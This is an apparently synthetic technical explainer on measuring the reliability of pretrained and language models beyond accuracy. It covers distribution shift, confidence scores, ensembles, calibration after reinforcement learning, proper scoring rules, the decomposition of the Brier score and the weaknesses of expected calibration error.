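# Measuring the reliability of pretrained models beyond accuracy

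## What reliability means and what accuracy leaves out

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model trained once on a large, broad dataset and then applied to many tasks, with or without further training. People usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Reliability also covers whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, whether its performance holds up on inputs unlike its training data, and how well it does on a new task after a handful of examples. For years, researchers mostly measured these properties separately, each with its own methods and datasets. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), from a team at Google and the University of Oxford, tested vision models on all of these properties and language models on all except learning from a few examples. It also introduced new models, named Plex, designed to do better on them.

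### From training data to a prediction

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) gave large pretrained models their other common name, foundation models. Most pretraining uses no human labels. Instead, the model learns to predict missing parts of raw data, such as a hidden word in a sentence. This self-supervision lets developers use web-scale datasets (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). To use the model for a particular task, a developer can fine-tune it by continuing its training on data for that task, or prompt it by describing the task in the input, which leaves the model unchanged.

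A model that classifies photographs of animals outputs a probability for every class *y* on its list when given a photograph *x*. For one photograph, it might output 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for wolf, and 0.10 for fox. Together, these probabilities form the predictive distribution, written p(*y*|*x*). The user typically sees only the top class, dog, and perhaps its probability, 0.70, which serves as a confidence score.

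Test accuracy is the fraction of labelled inputs, none of them used in training, for which the model's top class matches the label. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, has roughly 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for testing. Training and test data normally come from the same source, and statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

Accuracy ignores the model's confidence, so a photograph to which the model assigns a 0.51 probability of dog counts the same as one to which it assigns 0.99. Accuracy is also an average over the whole test set, so a user can't use it to determine whether the model's answer for a particular photograph is wrong. And it describes performance on data from the test set's source, which may differ from the data the model is later used on.

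Tran and colleagues encountered that last problem with retinal scans used to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. On test scans from the same source as the training data, the best earlier system, an ensemble (several models with pooled predictions) trained from scratch, reached 91.6% accuracy, and the large Plex model reached 90.0%. On scans from a different patient population and different equipment, the ensemble fell to 87.6% and Plex to 88.8%. The gaps are small, but an evaluator who chose by ordinary test accuracy would have picked the system that did worse on the new scans.

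### The definition and its ten tests

Tran and colleagues define a reliable model as one that has strong predictive performance and also performs consistently well over many tasks in three areas. Its probabilities should indicate when it is likely to be wrong (uncertainty), it should predict well on data that differ from the training data (robust generalization), and it should learn efficiently from new data (adaptation). The same model should do well in all three areas without being redesigned or tuned for each test. This requirement addresses a problem in earlier research, where methods built for a single test often improved the score on that test but worsened performance on other tasks.

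The team split the three areas into ten types of task:

| Area | Task type | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Are answers given 80% confidence right 80% of the time? |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | If the model abstains when unsure, how good are the answers that remain? |
| Uncertainty | Open-set recognition | Do the scores single out inputs that belong to none of the known classes? |
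| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Where human labellers disagree, do the probabilities match the split? |
| Robust generalization | In-distribution generalization | How good are predictions on new data from the same source? |
| Robust generalization | Covariate shift | How good are they when the inputs look different but the right labels do not change? |
| Robust generalization | Subpopulation shift | How good are they on groups that were rare or absent in training? |
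| Adaptation | Active learning | Can the model's own scores pick out the examples most worth labelling? |
| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | How good are predictions after a few labelled examples per class? |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | Do the confidence scores still work after so few examples? |

The table still includes accuracy, but alongside other measures. Accuracy is used to assess in-distribution generalization, and again under distribution shift and after few-shot learning.

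There is nothing special about the number ten. The workshop abstract for *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 task types over 36 datasets, while the full paper lists 10 over 40. The task types also overlap, since few-shot uncertainty is largely calibration and open-set recognition repeated on a model that has seen little data. Other researchers choose a different scope. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers uncertainty and distribution shift together with bias, security, alignment with human values and explainability. Ten tests might be unnecessary if a better model did better on each of them. Tran and colleagues found that most of their measures improve together with pretraining performance, but calibration was an exception.

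The word "reliability" comes from reliability engineering, which assesses risk and fault tolerance in machines and other systems, and it has a stricter meaning there. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international standard that defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. The definition in *PLEX* has a broad set of tests instead of a time interval and stated conditions.

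Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that this kind of substitution changes the question. A benchmark score summarizes behaviour on selected tasks. Reliability in the engineer's sense is the probability that future use will be free of failures, and it depends on who the user is. Two people can run the same program, and one can hit a fault every day while the other never enters the input that triggers it. The objection is sound, but the ten tests are still useful because they measure properties on which freedom from failure depends. To turn the results into a failure rate for one hospital or one help desk, an evaluator also needs test data that resemble the inputs there. NIST similarly asks that every accuracy figure be paired with a realistic test set that represents the expected use. For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps,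 researchers have proposed other definitions of reliability, based on repeated runs.

### Kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution when the training and test data have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels, P_train(*x*, *y*) = P_test(*x*, *y*). In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call test data out-of-distribution whenever this equality fails. It can fail in several ways, which Tran and colleagues illustrate with dogs. Suppose a team has trained a classifier on photographs of dogs labeled by breed.

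Someone now gives the model a drawing of a dog. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs P(*x*) has changed but the relation P(*y*|*x*) between input and label has not. A drawing of a poodle is still labeled "poodle." The correct label is on the model's list, so an evaluator can still measure accuracy.

If the test set consists only of terriers, this is a subpopulation shift. The training data included terriers among many other breeds, so the test set may contain nothing new to the model. But a weakness on terriers that barely affected the average over all dogs now determines the whole score. This case can also fit the formula for covariate shift, since P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) may stay the same. Evaluators name it separately because they test for it differently, by dividing the data into groups and looking at the group on which the model performs worst.

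The third kind is semantic shift, such as when the breed classifier is given a photograph of a coyote. No breed on its list is correct, so accuracy can't measure how well it handles the photograph. The classifier should instead flag the photograph as outside the known classes, a task called open-set recognition.

These changes can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes, and a drawing of a coyote would be far from the training data on both. In *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) add label uncertainty as a fourth type of out-of-distribution data, for pictures on which human labellers disagree. This type fits the category less well, because ambiguous pictures also appear in ordinary training data.

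Inconsistent terminology can mislead anyone comparing results. "Out-of-distribution" in its current broad sense covers the drawing, the terriers and the coyote, while open-set recognition concerns only the coyote. Yet many authors write "out-of-distribution detection" when they mean the detection of new classes. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses the phrase that way. Tran and colleagues also do so in one place, although their footnote explains the broader sense. A claim that a model is "good out-of-distribution" can therefore mean that it labels drawings correctly or that coyotes can be detected from its scores, and a model may meet only one of these conditions.

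### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical classifiers, A, B and C, each label the same 1,000 inputs, and each is right on 900. They differ only in how much confidence they assign to their labels.

| Classifier | Confidence | Right | Error rate, all inputs | Error rate without the least confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on all 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 98% on 800, 58% on 200 | 784 + 116 = 900 | 10% | 2% |
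| C | 90% on all 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the operator lets each classifier abstain on the 200 inputs where its confidence is lowest. For B, these are the inputs marked 58%, and they contain 84 of its 100 errors. The other 800 contain 16 errors, an error rate of 2%. A and C each give all 1,000 inputs the same score, so the operator can only remove 200 at random. This removes about 20 errors and 180 right answers, leaving about 80 errors in 800, the same 10% error rate as before.

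B's lower error rate comes with 116 fewer right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake is. Tran and colleagues point out that the harm of a mistake can outweigh the benefit of being right, so it is sometimes better to give no answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 5, and an abstention scores 0. If they answer everything, all three classifiers score 900 − 500 = 400 points. With 200 abstentions, B scores 784 − 80 = 704. C, which abstains on 200 inputs at random, scores about 720 − 400 = 320.

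C's stated confidence of 90% matches its accuracy, while A's 99% overstates its accuracy by nine points. This difference matters to a user who will act on an answer only if the chance of error is at most one in fifty. Going by the stated confidence, this user accepts every answer from A and is wrong one time in ten. The user accepts nothing from C, which is correct given the requirement. From B, the user accepts the 800 answers marked 98%, and 2% of them are wrong, as expected. Because C gives every answer the same confidence, it can't help the user choose among them. An evaluator who checks only whether stated confidence matches accuracy will miss that B's confidence separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

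Real models seldom split their inputs as neatly as B. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters was right on 49.6% of questions when it answered all of them. Removing the fifth it was least certain about raised its accuracy to 53.7% with a confidence score based on how widely the model spread its probabilities over the answers, and to 55.9% with a score that used the order of the answer options. Most of the errors remained with either score.

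It is easy to find models that are equally accurate but behave differently. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked language models 6,000 factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (on its high reasoning setting) each got 39% right. Of the questions it did not get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly, compared with 81% for GPT-5; the rest were abstentions or partly correct answers. Over the whole test, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but had the best overall score, because that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

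*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows an even sharper contrast. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that matched the reference description 38.80% of the time, but Llama gave false answers to 30.00% of the questions and Gemma to 58.67%, so Llama declined nearly a third and Gemma almost none. Declining more often doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, though. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions in the same test, and a model that answers fewer than half of them may be of little use.

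### The evaluator's first decision

Before choosing a metric or a dataset, an evaluator has to establish which decisions will depend on the model's output. Zhao asks for something similar, and distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often the model will fail in use. Hard, unusual inputs are good for finding faults, but counting the failures they cause gives a poor estimate of the failure rate users will see, unless the evaluator corrects for how rare such inputs are.

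A clinic may want to send doubtful scans to a specialist and let the model handle the rest. The evaluator then needs to know how fast errors fall as the model defers more often, and B does better than A and C on this measure. If the clinic will also act on the probabilities themselves, for instance by treating every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, the evaluator needs to test their calibration separately.

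A customer-service program has to decide whether to accept or reject a request when a customer asks for something the company does not offer. To evaluate this, the evaluator needs a test set that mixes supported and unsupported requests, and a measure of how well the model's scores separate the two. A hospital that wants to use a model from another country has to decide whether to trust it in a new setting, so it needs accuracy and probability scores on its own patients' data. If it plans to retrain the model on a few local cases, it needs the same measurements again afterwards.

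A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the next. B's confidence separates its safe answers from its doubtful ones on the 1,000 inputs in the example, but those inputs all belong to classes it was trained on. If B classifies dog breeds, it may still label a coyote a German shepherd with 98% confidence.

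## Getting a confidence score from the model

Every test of a model's uncertainty starts with a number for each answer. How an evaluator gets that number depends on whether the model provides probabilities for a fixed list of classes, probabilities for the words it generates, or only text. Some methods produce an uncertainty score, which is higher for more doubtful answers. Reversing its sign gives a confidence score that can rank the answers but may not be a probability.

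### Scores from a classifier

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to 1: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The simplest confidence score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. Another is the margin, which is the largest probability minus the second largest. Entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how widely the model spreads its probability across classes. It ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all K classes have equal probability.

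All three scores come from the same run of the model that produced the answer, but they can rank inputs differently. Suppose the animal classifier gives these probabilities for three photographs:

| Photograph | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

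An operator who can send only one photograph to a human would send photograph 3 based on the maximum probability or the entropy, but photograph 2 based on the margin, because the probabilities of dog and wolf are closest there. Photograph 2 is the safest of the three by entropy, since the model gives fox essentially no probability. With only two classes, the three scores always produce the same ranking.

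Tran and colleagues used the maximum to detect unknown classes, entropy to decide which retinal scans to refer to a doctor, and the margin to choose which examples to label next. They also tested Mahalanobis scores, which measure how far an input is from the training data and are mainly used to detect unknown classes.

The maximum softmax probability is a hard baseline to beat on familiar data, despite its reputation for overconfidence. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model, to separate simple sentences from complex ones, and compared nine uncertainty methods. The maximum softmax probability did well on nearly all of their quality measures, but it was less dependable when the text came from a new domain or a language with little data. In those cases, scores from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model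 several times with random parts switched off and averages the results, were more dependable.

### Scores from generated text

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, even when the probability of each token is the same. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores about 0.35.

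The usual correction is the geometric mean, (p_1 × … × p_n)^(1/n), which is 0.9 for both answers. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a ten-token answer contains nine tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.30, the geometric mean is 0.88. The lowest token probability, 0.30, is a better warning in this case. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that such scores depend on how the evaluator combines the token probabilities, and that length and phrasing can distort them.

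Average conditional entropy is the mean entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions. It uses the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens the model did not choose. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if a single alternative has the other half, and 2.65 if fifty alternatives share it equally.

Both kinds of token score mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign high probability to one city's name but split its probability between opening with "It is" and "The capital is". One way to address this is to sample several answers to the same question and compare their meanings. Suppose five samples for the capital of Australia are "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "The city of Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney". If we compare exact strings, "Sydney" is the most common answer, with two votes out of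 five. If we group the answers by meaning, Canberra gets three votes, for an agreement score of 0.6.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues published a further version in *Nature* in 2024. A second model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. Semantic entropy is −Σ q_c ln q_c, where q_c is the share of answers in group c. For example, if five answers, two of them identical, fall into groups of three and two, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the semantic entropy is 0.67. Treating each distinct string as its own group would give 1.33, about half of which would come only from variation in phrasing. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can weight each group by the summed probability of its answers instead of the number of answers.

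Sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If all five answers had been "Sydney", agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0. Decoding also needs some randomness, or the samples will all be identical. Since the answer shown to the user often comes from a separate run with little randomness, the evaluator should measure how many samples agree with that answer.

Another approach is to have the model judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True). As Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, P(True) differs from P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". A model learns to predict P(IK) from the question alone, before answering.

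The model can also state its confidence in its reply. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to ask: for a single number, for several candidate answers with a probability each, or for a full distribution that sums to 1 and includes "None of the above". A model asked for a single number can focus on its leading answer, whereas a distribution requires it to divide the probability among the candidates. If the model expresses its confidence in words, such as "I am not very sure", the evaluator needs a rule for converting the phrase into a number, such as 0.3. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

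| Score | Formula | Cost beyond the answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, margin, entropy | from p_1 … p_K | none | class probabilities |
| Mean token probability | (p_1 × … × p_n)^(1/n) | none | token probabilities |
| Lowest token probability | min p_t | none | token probabilities |
| Average conditional entropy | mean over positions of −Σ p ln p | none | next-token distributions |
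| Agreement | share of M samples that match the answer | M more answers | text |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ q_c ln q_c over groups of meaning | M more answers, plus comparisons of pairs | text |
| P(True) | probability of "True" after question and answer | one short run | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | the number in the reply | a few tokens | text |

### Changing the model to improve its scores

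These formulas use only what the model already computes. A developer who can train the model may also change it to make its probabilities more informative.

The best-known method is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictive distributions of several copies of a network, each trained separately from a different random start. Suppose three networks trained on dog breeds are given a photo of a coyote. One assigns 96% to German shepherd, one 96% to husky and one 96% to collie, and each assigns 2% to the other two breeds. The average is 33% for each breed, so the ensemble's confidence is low even though each network's was high. An ensemble needs several times the memory and computation of one network.

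BatchEnsemble approximates an ensemble of separate models with one shared set of weights. Each member *i* has two short vectors, r_i and s_i, which rescale the rows and columns of a shared matrix W_0. The member's weight matrix is W_i = W_0 ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ), where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W_0 has about 1.05 million entries and each member adds only 2,048. Three members add 0.6% to the parameter count, whereas two more full copies would add 200%. In Plex, Tran and colleagues generally used BatchEnsemble only in the last two blocks of the network, which limits the extra computation.

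A Gaussian process last layer makes the model less certain about inputs far from its training data. It replaces the final layer with one that gives each logit a mean and a variance. If φ(x) is the vector of features for input x, and the rows of the matrix Φ are the feature vectors of the training examples, the variance is φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x). Suppose there are two features and all 99 training examples have the features (1, 0). A new input with the same features gets a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. An input with the features (0, 1), unlike anything in training, gets a variance of 1. The higher variance pulls the class probabilities towards an even split.

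A heteroscedastic last layer is designed for data whose labels are uncertain, such as a photograph that some people label a dog and others a wolf. It treats the logits as random and learns to predict, for each input, how much they vary and which classes vary together. It then averages over this variation to get the final probabilities. With thousands of classes, a table covering every pair would be too large, so the layer uses a compressed version.

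### Which changes helped in the Plex study

Tran and colleagues compared these methods by ranking them on 139 measurements for vision and 54 for language. BatchEnsemble with a heteroscedastic last layer had the best average rank in vision, and BatchEnsemble with a Gaussian process last layer had the best in language. These two combinations became Plex. The ranking mixes accuracy with measures of confidence, so a high rank doesn't by itself show that a method gives better confidence scores.

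The language result also depends on how much memory and computing is available. A deep ensemble with Gaussian process layers almost always did best on two of the three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying what a customer is asking for. But it needed about ten times the memory and computing, so the team ruled it out for large models.

Monte Carlo dropout did best on the third language task, detecting toxic comments. With medium-sized models, it scored 0.904 on comments from the same source as the training data and 0.831 on comments from news sites, compared with 0.895 and 0.816 for Plex. Only about 10% of the training comments were toxic, and the team suggested that such imbalance makes it important to capture uncertainty inside the network as well as at its output. Their results fit this explanation only partly, because BatchEnsemble also varies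 the inner layers but scored 0.810 on the news-site comments, below the unmodified model's 0.820.

Moving up one model size took about four times the compute, roughly as much as running four copies of the smaller model, and the larger model tended to beat the four-member ensemble. A developer with a fixed compute budget should therefore try a larger model before a full ensemble, and consider adding BatchEnsemble to either, since it needs little extra compute.

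In vision, BatchEnsemble worked better when applied during both pretraining and fine-tuning than during fine-tuning alone. For the last-layer methods, fine-tuning alone worked about as well, so a team that downloads a pretrained model can still get most of the benefit of a new last layer. A customer who can use a model only through a provider's interface can't apply any of these methods and has to rely on token probabilities, sampled answers or the model's stated confidence.

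### Comparing the signals in newer language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on which signal is best. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only text, across four models and four dataset settings, and none was best in every case. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, as did hybrids that combine several signals.

Sampling more answers does not always help much. Yang and colleagues tested how well different signals predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can solve a mathematics problem in at least one of five attempts. They used macro F1, which averages the quality of the "can solve" and "can't solve" predictions and has a maximum of 1. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with about a fifth of the computation. Untrained methods that used only the question scored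 at most 0.57, so in this test the model's signals became useful only after it attempted the problem.

Stated confidence tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be correct. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests such as logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%.

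Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal, and Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They took answers from five open models on four question sets, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's token probability. They compared the signals by AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question but 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Which signal looks better can therefore depend on the prompt used to measure token probability, which some published comparisons don't report.

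The second figure is the relevant one for a system that decides whether to show its own answer, because the system reads the probability under the prompt it uses. By that figure, token probability ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence. The main experiment covered short answers, given without written reasoning, from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

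### After reinforcement learning

Many recent models have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards right answers. The reward usually doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured how this training affects calibration on mathematics problems, using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. ECE already exceeded 0.3 in all the base models, and the training made their overconfidence worse.

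*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined many sampled outputs per question and found that the probability of the final answer token was already high and varied little. Training that rewards only correctness therefore has few cautious outputs to reinforce. The high values are unsurprising, because once a model has written out its reasoning, the final token mostly repeats the conclusion. Its probability then measures whether the answer fits the reasoning, which may itself be wrong. Sampling the whole reasoning again and comparing the conclusions avoids this problem but takes far more compute.

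The training algorithm also affects calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biology experiments. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each sampled output relative to others for the same question, produced overconfident probabilities, while PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated ones. Removing the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards within each group of outputs fixed the overconfidence.

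Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's self-knowledge when the reward depends on it. Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for correctly judging, before answering, whether it could solve a problem. The macro F1 of these judgments on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, slightly higher than the score from using agreement among five samples, and the model's ability to solve the problems did not fall.

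Reasoning models don't always state their confidence badly. Michael and colleagues found that five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on the age-at-death questions, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. This doesn't contradict the mathematics results, because the task is different. The chat group also included older and smaller models, so reasoning may not fully explain the gap.

### Prompts, missing probabilities and unreadable replies

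Prompt wording affects the size of confidence scores as well as their ranking. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that produced them. Most of the effect came from the instruction, so a report needs to give the full prompt. Any threshold for accepting answers has to be based on scores obtained with the prompt that the finished system will use.

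A model's stated confidence is even less informative when it rates an answer it didn't generate. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. On one question set, replacing an accepted alternative spelling with the standard form of the same answer raised stated confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

Token probabilities may be unavailable. Wang and Zhang write that many commercial models don't provide them, while *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, reports that closed models often return them along with the most likely alternative tokens. Since providers differ, the evaluator should check the model before choosing a score. With a short list of alternatives, the evaluator can only estimate entropy, because the rest of the distribution is missing.

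Models often state their confidence in round numbers. In the age-at-death test, Michael and colleagues found rounded values in 91.4% of the chat models' replies and 61.1% of the reasoning models'. If hundreds of answers have a stated confidence of 0.9, a threshold has to accept or reject them all together.

Some replies contain no usable number. Kim and Kang's program looked for a number after the label "Probability:" and otherwise took the first number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, it still failed to find a usable answer and score in 10.2% of replies, often because a long answer reached the length limit before the model gave a score. Dropping these replies removes long answers in particular, and their questions may be harder or easier than the rest. An evaluator should report how many replies were lost and repeat the analysis counting them as abstentions or errors.

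## Scoring the probabilities

One wrong answer doesn't show that a model's 70% confidence was misplaced, so an evaluator has to score probabilities over many answers. Some scoring formulas reward a forecaster for reporting a probability that differs from its real estimate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem at the US Weather Bureau, where a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, and proposed a score that removes this incentive.

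### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class, −ln p(*y*|*x*). The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). The evaluator averages either score over the test set, and lower is better.

For the earlier photograph, the model gave probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for wolf and 0.10 for fox. If the animal is a dog, the log loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.14. If it is a wolf, the log loss is 1.61 and the Brier score is 1.14.

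Many evaluations of language models use a shorter version of the Brier score that scores only the chosen answer. If *p* is the confidence in that answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is (*p* − *y*)². For the photograph, this is 0.09 if the animal is a dog and 0.49 if it is not. The short version runs from 0 to 1 and the original from 0 to 2, so a report has to state which one it uses. Below, "Brier score" means the short version unless otherwise stated, and log loss also treats each answer as either right or wrong.

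A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory and trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. For a yes-or-no event, the proof takes only a few lines. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability *q* and report *p*. The expected Brier score is

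q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with slope (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at p = q.

The distance |p − y|, an equally natural formula, fails this test. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. The forecaster does better by claiming certainty, so a model trained on this score would learn to be overconfident.

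Log loss and the Brier score differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.61. At 99.99%, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, while the log loss doubles to 9.21. At 100%, the log loss is infinite, and one such answer makes the average for the whole test set infinite. Log loss therefore suits uses where a near-certain error would be disastrous. The Brier score is safer if some test labels may be wrong, because a single bad label can't dominate the average.

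### Splitting the Brier score

A single average doesn't tell an evaluator why a model scored badly. The Brier score has the advantage that it splits exactly into three parts. Sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence. Group *k* contains n_k of the *n* answers, with confidence p_k, and a share a_k of them is right. Let *a* be the accuracy over all answers. Then

Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − a_k)² + a(1 − a) − Σ (n_k/n)(a_k − a)².

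The first part is the calibration error, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the base uncertainty, a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. A model that gave every answer a confidence of a would get this score. The third is the resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between groups. It lowers the score because a model with high resolution has separated its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

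The three classifiers from the first section were each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, so each has a base uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A gave every answer a probability of 99%, B gave 98% to 800 answers and 58% to the other 200, and C gave every answer 90%.

| Classifier | Calibration error | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0081 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0981 | 0.470 | 0.09 |
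| B | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 | 0.214 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0 |

A's calibration error is (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081. B's resolution is 0.8 × (0.98 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.90)² = 0.0256. C has no calibration error and no resolution, so its probabilities do not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

B and C both have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), shown in the last column. But as Brier pointed out in 1950, good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this concentration sharpness, and they say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

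The split also shows what an operator can fix afterwards. Replacing each of A's 99% scores with 90% removes all of its calibration error and turns A into C, but no relabelling of C's scores can turn it into B.

Base uncertainty depends on how hard the test is, so Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when the forecasts cover exactly the same situations. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which here would be 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a)). It is 0.28 for B, 0 for C and −0.09 for A. Skill scores are generally not proper, though a forecaster gains very little by misreporting when there are many independent forecasts. They are best used as a supplement to the Brier score.

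### Expected calibration error and its faults

ECE is the number most papers report for calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed it as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. They used 15.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence, conf_m, and the share of right answers, acc_m.
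4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers: ECE = Σ (n_m/n) |acc_m − conf_m|.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy, acc_m, against its confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few answers. Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error, the largest such gap, for high-risk uses.

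ECE depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.499, all right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.501, all wrong. With 15 equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.501 in each group, so the ECE is 0.501. If every answer had a confidence of exactly 0.5, the ECE would be 0 with either number of bins, so with ten bins, changing each score by only 0.001 can raise the ECE from 0 to 0.501. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies this discontinuity in detail.

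Some evaluators use bins with equal numbers of answers instead, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes. This avoids nearly empty bins, but the boundaries remain arbitrary.

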